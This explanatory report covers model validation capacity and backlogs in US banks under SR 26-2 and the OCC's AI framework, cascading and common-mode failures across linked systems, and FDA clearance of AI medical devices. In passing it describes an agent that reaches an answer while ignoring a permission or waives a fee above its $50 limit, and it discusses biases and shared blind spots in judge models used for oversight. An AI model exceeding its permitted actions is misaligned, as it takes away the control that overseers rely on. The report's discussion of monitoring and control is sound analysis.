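# Validation capacity for AI models in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and how failures cascade between linked systems

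## What validating a model takes and how a failure spreads

Banks use statistical and AI models to price loans and detect fraud, hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting sicker, and power companies use them to forecast demand. A bad model can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, so someone other than its builder should check it first. Validation is an independent check that a model performs well enough for a stated use, with its limits made known. Validation capacity is the amount of validation that the available people, data, time and test facilities can complete in a given period, and a backlog is the set of validations that are due but unfinished. Banks, hospitals and power grids depend on one another and on a few technology suppliers, so a fault that a validator misses in one of them can harm people in another.

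Checking a model often takes longer than getting it running. At Stanford Health Care, Epic's patient-records software already included a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying within a year, and pulling its scores took about one person-hour. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, logged task by task the time they spent auditing the model in three departments. The audits took an average of 115 person-hours per department, or nearly three weeks of full-time work, spread over eight to ten months. In two of the departments, they also audited a second model, which Stanford had built. About 40 of the 115 hours went on reworking code and slides, and they thought a repeat could take 75. The audits covered only reliability and fairness, so a full validation would probably have taken longer.

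### What counts as validation

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators, describes validation for statistical models and the kinds of AI that neither generate content nor act on their own. A validator evaluates whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. The agencies want "effective challenge", which means review by people who know enough to criticise the model, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get it changed. The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it a junior analyst could find a flaw and nobody would have to act on it.

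Developers run some of the same tests as validators, such as trying the model on cases they held back while building it or on data from a later period than the one it learned from. Unlike the developers, a validator has no stake in the launch. The validator reviews the developers' evidence and asks questions they had little reason to ask, such as whether staff will use the model the way the developers assumed.

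Benchmark scores are weaker evidence still. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, the same for everybody, and is good for comparing models. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, call benchmarks "sampling instruments". A language model can do well on general questions about finance and still fail on one bank's internal policies or local terminology. They work at Prometeia, which has experience validating such systems for financial institutions, but they don't report how often high-scoring models fail in real banks. That figure is hardly necessary, because a benchmark that leaves out a bank's own documents cannot show how a model handles them.

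Monitoring begins after deployment and is meant to catch drift, a change in performance caused by changes in the data, the users or the model. It needs a standard to measure against, which validation provides. A hospital that monitors a model without validating it first can tell that performance has changed, but not whether it was acceptable to begin with.

### One validation from start to finish

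An organisation first needs a model inventory, which is a list of the models it uses or is developing. It sorts these models into risk tiers by how much harm an error could do, and a model's tier determines how deeply and how often validators examine it. The Fed calls the underlying idea materiality, which combines how much business depends on a model's output with what the output is used for.

Validation starts from the model's stated use, because nobody can say whether a model is accurate until someone decides what people will do with its output. The Stanford team tested the same Epic model with two thresholds. It flagged patients at an estimated risk of 15% in primary care, where patients are less ill, and at 45% on the hospital wards. The main shortage at this step is of doctors, loan officers or control-room engineers who know the work and have an afternoon to explain it.

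Outcome data is scarce. A validator needs cases like the ones the model will meet, with known outcomes. For a model that predicts death within a year, that means waiting a year. Lu and colleagues instead asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care), and counted a "no" as a high-risk patient. These answers are an unreliable substitute for outcomes. In a review of 16 earlier studies that Lu and colleagues cite, doctors' answers caught anywhere from 12% to 93% of actual deaths. The doctors could also see the flags from Stanford's own model while they answered, which biased the comparison in that model's favour. Even this substitute data was slow to collect. Where the team had to canvass colleagues, sending the requests took about 24 hours, organising a gift of chocolates took another 24, and giving and recording the answers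 took 9.

The number of cases needed to validate a model depends on how common the outcome is. Lu and colleagues measured the ratio of observed to expected events, O/E, which is 1 when a model's predicted risks add up to the right total. They wanted a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.34 around a true value of 1. The standard error of the logarithm of O/E is roughly √((1 − p)/(Np)), where N is the number of patients and p is the share who have the outcome. With p at 0.7 they needed 19 patients, and with p at 0.2 they needed 176. For an outcome that affects 2 patients in 100, the same formula gives more than 2,000. A small hospital may not see that many suitable patients in a year. This is an obstacle to local validation, which means testing a model on the data and working practice of the site that will use it.

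Next the validator examines the design, including the assumptions, the inputs, and the choice of method and training data. The bottleneck here is access to the vendor's model. Vendors often treat code and data as trade secrets, but the Fed holds that the bank must still understand what it bought. When the industry association ProSight (2026) surveyed banks' model risk staff, only 2% rated vendors highly for explaining the black-box parts of their products. Some vendors do better, such as Epic, whose brief for the mortality model disclosed the method and its 46 inputs. Where a vendor discloses less, a validator can still usefully compare the model's output with another model's, but learns little about why the two differ.

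The next step is to test the model on cases it has not seen. In primary care, the Epic model flagged 30 of 338 patients. Doctors agreed with 25 of those flags, but the model missed 43 of the 68 patients they considered high-risk. A clinic might accept that if it wants a short list of people to talk to first, but it should not if it wants to miss nobody. Test environments are in short supply at this step. The Stanford team could not retrieve Epic's past scores, so it worked from a single day's snapshot for each department. Shadow mode, in which staff run the model on live data without letting its output affect decisions, is cleaner, but it requires a live connection, storage and somebody to look after both.

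Overall figures can hide a group for which the model hardly works, so the validator breaks the results down by group to find the model's limits. In inpatient oncology, the Epic model caught 27% of high-risk patients overall but none of the 13 Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". Lu and colleagues lean towards thinking that the model underestimated these men's risk, but because they judged it against doctors' opinions, they could not rule out that the doctors had overestimated the risk. Many other groups had fewer than ten usable patients, too few to draw conclusions. Outcome data runs out fastest in these breakdowns because every split leaves fewer cases.

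Somebody with authority then approves the model, approves it with conditions or rejects it. The main constraint at this stage is time. The Fed accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is finished. It advises the bank to tell those affected about the limits and to add controls, such as a cap on the model's use. Some models in a validation backlog may therefore already be in use.

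The last part of validation is a monitoring plan, which sets out what staff will measure, how often, and at what value they will intervene. Monitoring also takes staff time, and the same people have next quarter's models to validate. *Model Risk*, a 2026 benchmarking study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found that model risk managers were taking on a growing AI workload while their resources stayed flat.

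### Why AI adds work

Part of the trouble is that some models are opaque. A validator can read through a simple formula with 46 inputs, like Epic's, and ask whether each weight makes sense. Stanford's own mortality model combines many decision trees and takes 13,189 inputs, which is too many to check this way. Large language models are even harder to follow. In ProSight's survey, 67% of respondents named explainability as a challenge in validating AI, more than any other challenge. A validator who cannot follow a model's reasoning has to rely on testing its outputs, which requires more cases when they are already scarce.

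Updates add to the work of validation because a validation holds only for the version tested. One respondent in a 2025 survey, in ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models*, warned that a machine learning model "may change several times in one day". A review that takes weeks cannot keep up with that. Payzun and colleagues propose treating each change of model, prompt template or document-search component as a controlled change, and rerunning a targeted set of tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. A newer model can score higher on benchmarks and still differ in what it refuses to answer or how reliably it uses other software. Payzun and colleagues also recommend staged rollout for high-impact systems, in which a change is released to a small share of systems first and extended only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from faults the tests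 missed, provided that they appear early and somebody is watching for them.

A credit model's predicted probabilities of default can be checked against which borrowers later default, but a credit memo drafted by a language model has no single correct version to compare it with. Experts have to read such output, which is slow, so many firms have a second language model assess it. Payzun and colleagues consider this necessary but list many biases in these judges, which tend to favour longer answers, the answer that comes first, and answers from models of their own family. Several judges can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a blind spot. The suggested remedy is to calibrate the judges against examples that humans have rated and to send strong disagreements to an expert. This saves reading time, but the judges themselves also have to be validated.

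When the system can also act, by calling other software or updating records, the validator has to check the recorded steps as well as the final answer. The system may have reached a correct answer by using the wrong source or ignoring a permission.

Finally, many applications are now built on the same general-purpose AI model, called a foundation model. A bank might use one to search its policy documents and to help assess borrowers. Each use needs its own validation because the errors differ, as do the people they hurt. A supplier could in principle pay once for independent tests of the foundation model itself and give the evidence to every customer, but each customer would still have to test its own documents, instructions and working practice.

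### Cascades and common-mode failures

A missed fault stays local until another system depends on the faulty one. One system depends on another when it needs the other's output or service to work. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sorted these dependencies into four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. In the extracts that Penn State World Campus reproduces, a dependency is physical when one system needs another's material output, "cyber" when it needs information, geographic when the systems are close together, and logical when the connection runs through something like human decisions. AI models mostly create cyber dependencies.

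A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one part causes the failure of others. Suppose a power line fails, the hospital's backup generator does not start, the computers stop, and the pharmacy can no longer see prescriptions. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu (2018), in *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems*, describe the pattern as a chain reaction, or domino effect, that begins with one component. According to the entry *Cascading Failure* in the online glossary CIPedia, infrastructure researchers who follow Rinaldi and colleagues use the term only for failures that spread from one infrastructure to another, while North America's grid reliability body uses it for the uncontrolled, successive loss of elements within the grid. The definition above covers both uses. Systems further down the chain may fail "through no malfunction of their own" (*Controlling Cascading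 Failure*), so even a perfect validation of the pharmacy's software would not have found the faulty generator.

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness, without one causing the next to fail. (Many engineers say "common cause" for much the same thing.) For example, two hospitals that run the same faulty software could both have outages on the same morning. Rinaldi and colleagues give a physical example, in which a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge. Current in the line has no effect on messages in the cable, but damage to the bridge can cut both.

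Shared faults make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose the software at each of two hospitals fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems are down together one day in 10,000, and on nearly every day with a failure, patients can go to the other hospital. If a shared fault causes all the failures, both systems are down one day in 100, and neither hospital can take the other's patients. Each hospital has the same average number of failures in both cases.

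Cascading and common-mode failures also need different remedies. A working backup generator stops a power failure from spreading to a hospital, but a backup computer does not protect against a software fault if it runs the same faulty software. One event can involve both kinds of failure, when a shared fault stops several systems at once and the systems that rely on them then fail too.

### Coupling, feedback and the cost of a missed fault

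Many dependencies never produce a cascade. Whether one does depends largely on tight coupling, an idea that the sociologist Charles Perrow brought into the study of accidents, which means that there is little slack or time between one step and the next. A hospital pharmacy that restocks every morning can't get through a two-day stoppage at its supplier as it could with a week's stock. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, a review of the engineering literature, that high coupling makes it easier for failures to spread and also makes systems harder to maintain, because work on one part disturbs the others. The remedies they list amount to redundancy, physical separation and enough distance. All of these cost money even when nothing fails, which makes them tempting to cut.

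Failures also spread when load shifts from a failed part to working ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, when a bridge on the I-85 motorway in Atlanta collapsed in 2017, its traffic moved to other roads and jammed them. Those roads were undamaged but could not carry the extra cars. Power lines can also be overloaded this way, which matters for the Italian blackout of 2003 and the mathematics it prompted.

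Feedback makes a failure worse because the effects act back on the cause. Rinaldi and colleagues mention a coal-fired power station that supplies electricity to the railway that delivers its coal. If the station's output drops, fewer trains run, less coal arrives, and output drops again. A small shortage can grow this way until someone breaks the loop, for example by burning stockpiled coal.

The expected harm from a fault in a model is q × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …), where q is the probability that the fault gets past validation and into use, pᵢ is the probability that it then brings down dependent system i, and Lᵢ is the loss if it does. The sum has one term for every system that relies on the model. Validation lowers q, and slack lowers the p's. For a given q, harm grows in proportion to what depends on the model, so an hour of a validator's time is worth most on the models with the most dependents.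 Feedback can raise the actual harm above a sum that counts only direct dependents.

Risk tiers can easily fail to reflect this, because each organisation ranks a model by the harm an error could do to its own business. If 500 customers each put a supplier's model in a low tier, none would spend much on checking it, even though the total harm across all 500 could be large. The Fed advises banks to assess their models' risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models and reliance on common data and methods. But a bank's inventory lists only the models that bank uses, so it would not show the supplier's other 499 customers.

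## How US banks validate a growing stock of models

In Risk.net's study of 44 banks, *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), some teams had 25 to 74 models to validate, while one very large US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999. Three federal agencies oversee how US banks manage their models: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The agencies publish guidance on validation and examine how banks carry it out, but each bank has to find and pay its own validators.

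### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the OCC and the Fed issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Fed's letter. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and in 2021 the agencies added a statement on models used to comply with money-laundering law. Effective challenge by independent experts was already central to practice under SR 11-7, and banks mostly secured that independence through reporting lines. In ProSight's 2026 survey, which describes that period, 89% of institutions had their model risk staff report to an independent control group such as risk management.

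The agencies began to loosen the guidance before they replaced it. In October 2025, the OCC announced that it would not give community banks negative feedback solely for the frequency or scope of their model validation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The OCC defines community banks as those with less than $30 billion in assets. It also told these banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some had been reading it that way. In a letter that month, the American Bankers Association argued that the model risk guidance predated recent technology and needed an update, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025).

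On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the guidance quoted earlier to define validation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and validation but gives banks much more freedom to decide how much of each a model needs. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A system that estimates the probability of fraud is therefore a model, but a fixed rule that blocks every card payment above $5,000 is not.

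Most of a bank's new freedom comes from judging materiality, or how much is at stake in a model's use. The agencies treat materiality separately from inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions it makes and problems in its data. Suppose a bank has two equally complex models, one that values $40 billion of mortgages and one that predicts who will open a marketing email. Their inherent risk may be similar, but the bank could classify the email model as immaterial. It could then just keep the model on a list, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

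Validation generally comes before a model's first use, except in the cases of urgent business need described earlier. The agencies also accept that timing and frequency depend on data limitations and "other practical constraints". They do not define these constraints, so a bank short of validators could easily count its staffing among them.

SR 26-2 also covers aggregate risk, the risk from a bank's models taken together. A bank might feed one forecast of house prices into its mortgage pricing, its loan-loss estimates and its capital planning. Three validators could each approve one of those models without noticing that a single bad forecast would throw off all three. This is a common-mode failure inside one bank, and finding it takes somebody whose job is to look across the inventory. (Regulators' market-wide stress tests look for similar trouble across banks.)

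The guidance has limited force because the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner would therefore have to connect a skipped validation to such a violation or practice before treating it as a finding.

The other provision excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to determine suitable controls through their own governance. SR 26-2 therefore covers a machine learning model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that drafts the memo recommending the loan, even if the loan officer relies more on the memo. The agencies planned to ask the industry for information on AI, including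 these systems.

### What supervisors asked about AI

The agencies remained interested in these systems after excluding them. The OCC's spring 2026 risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), listed "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI. By June, examiners from the OCC and the Fed were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to three unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The examiners also asked whether a bank had a "kill switch" for its AI systems and who had authority to use it, how the bank checked its vendors' subcontractors, and whether it could leave a vendor after a safety breach.

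By October, regulators' questions had shifted towards AI agents. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC were asking what limits banks put on agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether the bank can audit an agent's decisions afterwards. They also asked about models developed in China. The inquiries went to large, mid-size and smaller banks. In both months, the sources described regulators as gathering information rather than telling banks what to do. Neither article mentions regulators asking how many systems were waiting for validation.

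On 4 November, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI in general, following an executive order in October, and the bulletin concerns ordinary bank uses such as fraud detection and customer service. It introduces a framework for OCC examiners, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 left out.

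The OCC's framework (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure or misuse. A simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Higher-consequence uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and "more independent validation". The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk and internal audit, and offers a sample scheme of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind the tiers, including whether a decision can be reversed, how much the system does on its own and how sensitive its data is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example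 of the second.

Parts of the framework would change how validators work. Steptoe explains that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run or a vendor can change it. The OCC also suggests that banks describe a system's permitted use in terms they can test. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may treat activity outside that use as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, if an agent may waive fees up to $50, a validator can count a $60 waiver as a failure even if the customer deserved it.

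The framework does not bind banks, though. Mayer Brown notes that its language is mostly permissive, describing what banks "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that departing from the framework is not by itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank must fix a problem. A head of validation can cite the framework when asking the finance department for more staff, but can't say that the OCC requires them.

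### What banks report about their own capacity

ProSight conducted its survey before SR 26-2 came out. Respondents at banks of every size said they had too few full-time validation staff, and most also wanted more support staff. Asked what stopped them from expanding, 69% named cost, 55% talent, 55% resources and 18% technology. This suggests that better testing software would help less than more funding and staff.

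Vendors' models take up much of that scarce time, since 88% of respondents' institutions outsource some part of the model lifecycle. Almost half of respondents (48%) said that no more than a tenth of their model vendors carry out an independent validation and share the evidence. When a vendor falls short, 54% issue a validation finding and 49% reconsider the model's risk rating, but only 14% stop using the vendor. Almost all respondents (96%) said they had ended no vendor relationships over model risk problems in the past three years. A vendor with trade secrets to protect has little reason to disclose more if dissatisfied customers still renew their contracts.

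The share of survey respondents whose institutions list AI systems in a separate inventory rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Of the respondents asked about systems in these inventories, 42% said they never validate them and 38% said they do so only sometimes. For AI systems classed as models, 87% said they validate them at least sometimes. Classification therefore seems to strongly affect how often banks validate a system, and a bank could reduce its validation workload just by moving AI systems from its model inventory to the separate one.

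These figures may overstate the problem. A separate inventory may hold many harmless tools, such as software that summarises meetings. Only 29% of respondents had reached the stage of continuously operating and monitoring any AI use case, so some of the unvalidated systems may not have been in use yet. ProSight's summary also omits the number of respondents and does not show whether the same institutions answered in both years, so part of the jump from 14% to 59% could come from a different mix of banks. ProSight's Model Validation Consortium, which ran the survey, has an interest in banks taking validation seriously. I still expect the gap between the lists to appear in a better survey, because 60% of respondents also said they do not validate AI systems classed as "non-model tools" at all.

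The Risk.net study suggests that human review is a weak substitute for testing. Most of ProSight's respondents (71%) rely on human review to control AI, and only 10% test how often a system makes things up. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks in the Risk.net study uses tools to measure whether human review of generative AI works. These banks, which include four of the six global systemically important banks that answered (those whose failure could endanger the wider financial system), track figures such as how many errors reviewers catch. A third of the banks in the study keep no logs for their generative AI models, so nobody there could check afterwards what the reviewer saw.

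A sample of 44 banks can show which practices exist, but it is much less useful for estimating how common they are. Each bank counts for more than two percentage points, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points around a figure of 50%. Risk.net also sells access to the detailed results, so it has a reason to emphasize the striking ones.

Moody's and Risk.net surveyed 79 model risk professionals in January and February 2026 for the Moody's report *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*. All the banks surveyed had more models than two years earlier. Growth exceeded 50% at 9% of retail banks, 16% of commercial banks and 17% of investment banks. About a fifth of commercial banks had more than 1,000 models, though many banks had fewer than 50. Because the 79 respondents were spread over three kinds of bank, 17% may be only a few people.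 Moody's also sells software for managing model inventories, so it benefits if banks think theirs are becoming hard to manage. The finding that inventories are growing is easier to trust than the growth rates, since it fits the expanding AI workload and flat resources in the 44-bank study.

### How a backlog builds up

Suppose a bank has 1,500 models, split equally into three tiers. It validates the top tier every two years, the middle tier every three and the bottom tier every five, so about 517 validations (500/2 + 500/3 + 500/5) fall due each year. If 115 validators each work 45 weeks a year, they supply 5,175 person-weeks, or about 10 for each validation. The two-year interval is realistic, as about three in four of ProSight's respondents fully validate their top tier at least that often.

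| Situation | Validations due each year | Person-weeks available for each | Yearly addition to the backlog if each still takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 models | 517 | 10.0 | none |
| 50% more models | 775 | 6.7 | about 260 |
| 50% more models, lowest tier dropped | 625 | 8.3 | about 110 |

The Stanford audits took 115 hours, well under the ten person-weeks available for each validation, but they covered only reliability and fairness. Validators also carry out periodic reviews, which are lighter than full validations. More than half of ProSight's respondents review even their lower-tier models every 12 months. If each review takes two days, reviewing all 1,500 models uses 600 person-weeks a year and leaves less than nine person-weeks for each validation, even if the inventory does not grow.

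With 50% more models, the bank would need about 172 validators to keep spending ten weeks on each validation. Dropping the lowest tier would remove a third of the models but only about a fifth of the work, because those models are validated only once every five years. Validating the top tier every three years instead of two would cut the work by almost as much, but it would be much riskier.

Delays start well before a team runs out of capacity. Suppose only one specialist at a bank can validate language-model applications, requests arrive at random, and the jobs vary widely in length around an average of ten weeks. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before work starts is the average job length multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the specialist's time in use. If the specialist is busy half the time, the average wait is 10 weeks. At 80% it is 40 weeks, and at 90%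 it is 90 weeks. Filling the remaining idle time with more work can make the queue far longer.

This formula applies to a single server, here the one specialist. In a team of 115 interchangeable validators, whoever is free takes the next model, so waits at the same u are much shorter, although they still rise steeply near full capacity. Managers can also spread scheduled validations over the year. They have less control over new models, vendor updates and unexpected problems, and 68% of ProSight's respondents said that a routine review sometimes triggers a new validation. The invented bank has no spare time for this unscheduled work even before its inventory grows. Once more work arrives than the team can finish, the backlog grows every year, and each urgent exception puts another unvalidated model into use.

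### Ways to stretch the same staff

Banks can try to use their validators' time better by tiering models more sharply by risk. Some of that time is probably wasted now, since banks in the Risk.net study complained of spending scarce resources on models of limited importance (*Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*). About 30% of ProSight's respondents already do not validate their lowest-risk models.

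A model in the wrong tier can stay there for years, because the validation that would have exposed the mistake never happens. A model's risk can also change with its use. An assistant that drafts emails for staff to check becomes riskier when the bank lets it send them, even though the model is the same. Monitoring for such changes costs less than validation, but it still takes staff time, and the business team that wants to send the emails has little incentive to report the change. A bank that stops validating a tier could spend part of the savings on validating a random sample of its models each year. If the sample turned up serious faults, the bank would know that its tiers were wrong.

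Banks can hire outside validators, as SR 26-2 accepts validation by "internal or outside parties". This suits a bank that needs a specialist for two months a year. It adds less capacity across the industry, because consultants come from the same pool of experts that banks hire from, and that pool is stretched when every bank is busy. Trade secrets also restrict outside validators, just as they restrict the bank's own staff. Outsourcing the model itself doesn't shift responsibility either. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the bank generally remains accountable even for an AI engine that is embedded in a vendor's product and comes from a company with which the bank has no contract.

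Outsourcing would work better if, as mentioned earlier, a vendor paid once for independent tests and shared the evidence. The American Bankers Association's letter proposed a similar scheme of voluntary standards and certification for AI suppliers. But the vendor's customers, who already depend on the same supplier, would then also share any mistake the common validator made. A certificate also goes out of date when the product changes. National Law Review (2026) warns that vendors may add AI functions or change the underlying model without updating the contract, so the scheme would work only if banks had a right to advance notice of such changes.

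Automation is the only one of these approaches that might keep up with a model that changes daily. Software can rerun thousands of test cases overnight, and a language model can grade the answers. The OCC's framework includes this "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, according to Greenberg Traurig. Banks in the Risk.net study are automating tests of generative AI, but few let a judge model contribute to sign-off without human involvement. WatersTechnology's *Bot's job?* reports that some quantitative analysts doubt AI can validate banks' models, while supervisors cautiously welcomed the idea.

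The analysts have good reason to doubt it. Besides having the biases described earlier, a judge model lacks the independence and standing that effective challenge requires, since it cannot refuse to approve a launch and take the argument to the chief risk officer. Software could sensibly run the repetitive tests, while people check a sample of the judge model's grades and make the decision.

Even then, software shortens only part of each validation. Suppose testing and documentation take six of the ten weeks, and software halves that. Each validation then takes seven weeks, and the team can finish about 739 a year, still short of the 775 the larger inventory needs. If the bank also drops the lowest tier, the team is busy about 85% of the time, which leaves some room for surprises. The bank is invented and the guess about software is optimistic, but a bank whose inventory grows this fast probably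 needs more than one remedy.

### More attention to risky models, or less scrutiny

Supporters of SR 26-2 say it lets banks move effort to the models that matter. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its work to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examination. If validators are spending months on trivial models, letting them stop should make banks safer. ProSight expects institutions to concentrate on their top tier of models and scale back elsewhere. Will Kutteh, the director of its consortium, argues that the foundations of sound practice stay the same even when the frequency of assessments changes. On this view, it was also reasonable to leave out generative AI, because guidance written for models that produce numerical estimates is poorly suited to chatbots.

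Critics can point to other changes at the agencies. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (September 2025) reported that regulators were postponing, narrowing or cancelling examinations, mostly on non-core matters but sometimes because of staff shortages. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* adds that staff cuts had left fewer experienced examiners, and that the OCC and FDIC had proposed a higher threshold for matters requiring attention. Most banks in the Risk.net study expected supervisory scrutiny of model risk to ease in the US and tighten in Europe. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objects that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

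The critics' case is stronger for generative and agentic AI, because many banks were validating little of it even before April and the later framework doesn't require them to do more. For conventional models, their case depends on how banks use the time they save. SR 26-2 would allow the invented bank, after growing by half and dropping its lowest tier, to keep all 115 validators and spend 8.3 weeks on each remaining validation instead of 6.7. It would also allow the bank to save money by cutting the team to about 93 and leaving each validation at 6.7 weeks.

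## What AI medical devices are tested for before FDA clearance

A US bank can use most models before anyone outside the bank has examined them, while a company that wants to sell AI software as a medical device usually needs permission first from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA reviewers read the company's evidence, but for nearly all AI devices, the company does not have to show that patients do better when doctors use the device.

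### How many devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. The 4 September 2026 version had 1,614 entries (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). The earliest dates from 1995, but about 60% are from 2023 or later.

| Period | Authorisations on the list |
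|---|---|
| 2020 | 114 |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 291 |
| 2023 | 226 |
| 2024 | 235 |
| 2025 | 335 |
| January to June 2026 | 181 |

(The figures for 2021–22 and 2023 come from subtracting Alshahrani's other totals.) The 2026 figure will probably rise, because the FDA adds some devices to the list after it has published the summaries of its decisions. That would also explain why *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found 331 authorisations for 2025 in a copy of the list downloaded in March. The FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries and does not claim that it is exhaustive, as MedTech Dive notes. On a 2025 copy of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the agency encouraged companies to put more detail in their public summaries so that it could identify devices built on large language models.

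Each entry is one authorisation, so a product can appear several times. The company Aidoc has 35 entries for six product names, mostly because it obtained separate clearances for different findings its software looks for. Alshahrani counts 1,195 devices without the repeats. About three-quarters of the entries are in radiology. A quarter are scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI that often improves the picture or positions the patient and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor.

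### How 510(k) clearance works

Of the 1,614 authorisations, 1,553 (96.2%) went through the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law. Suppose a company has written software that reads CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts the stroke team when it finds signs of a blocked artery. The company first states the software's intended use. "Alerts a specialist to a suspected blockage" is a more modest claim than "diagnoses stroke" and needs less evidence.

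Next the company picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. This is easy for stroke-alert software. In 2018, the FDA authorised the first such software through De Novo, a route for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. That decision created a new category, in which 27 groups of manufacturers have since obtained 85 clearances, according to Alshahrani.

The company then argues that its software is substantially equivalent to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Here, the company would compare the two products' inputs, outputs and methods.

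The company also submits performance evidence, which for image-reading software usually comes from running the software on stored scans that experts have already read. The company reports sensitivity, the share of blocked arteries that the software detects, and specificity, the share of clear scans that it correctly does not flag. When the FDA creates a category through De Novo, it can also set "special controls" that later products in that category have to meet, so a 510(k) submission can involve a good deal of testing.

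FDA reviewers read the file and clear the device if they accept the comparison. Otherwise, the company can try De Novo or, for a high-risk device, premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only 21 entries on the list (1.3%) went through premarket approval.

A company generally does not have to test its software on patients in a clinical trial (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*). It also does not have to show that alerts lead to faster treatment or fewer deaths. Software could detect 95% of blocked arteries without helping any patients if the stroke team was already on its way each time.

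Comparison with a predicate can also let old weaknesses persist, since the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced many AI devices back to predicates without AI. Windecker and colleagues add that FDA rules let a company use a device as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

The FDA describes its work more favourably, saying in a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that listed devices had passed "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether studies covered suitably diverse patients. Reviewers may well check accuracy carefully and still have no evidence on outcomes. Alshahrani also points out that 510(k) is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind, so its heavy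 use for AI is not by itself a sign of weak oversight.

### Updates approved in advance

A clearance covers the version that the FDA reviewed. Companies have traditionally had to resubmit a device after significantly improving it. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified eight such products among 69 AI devices for detection, diagnosis and triage. Resubmission is slow and uses up reviewers' time when makers could retrain their software every month.

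A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve future updates in advance. In its original submission, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will build and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release those changes without a new submission. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

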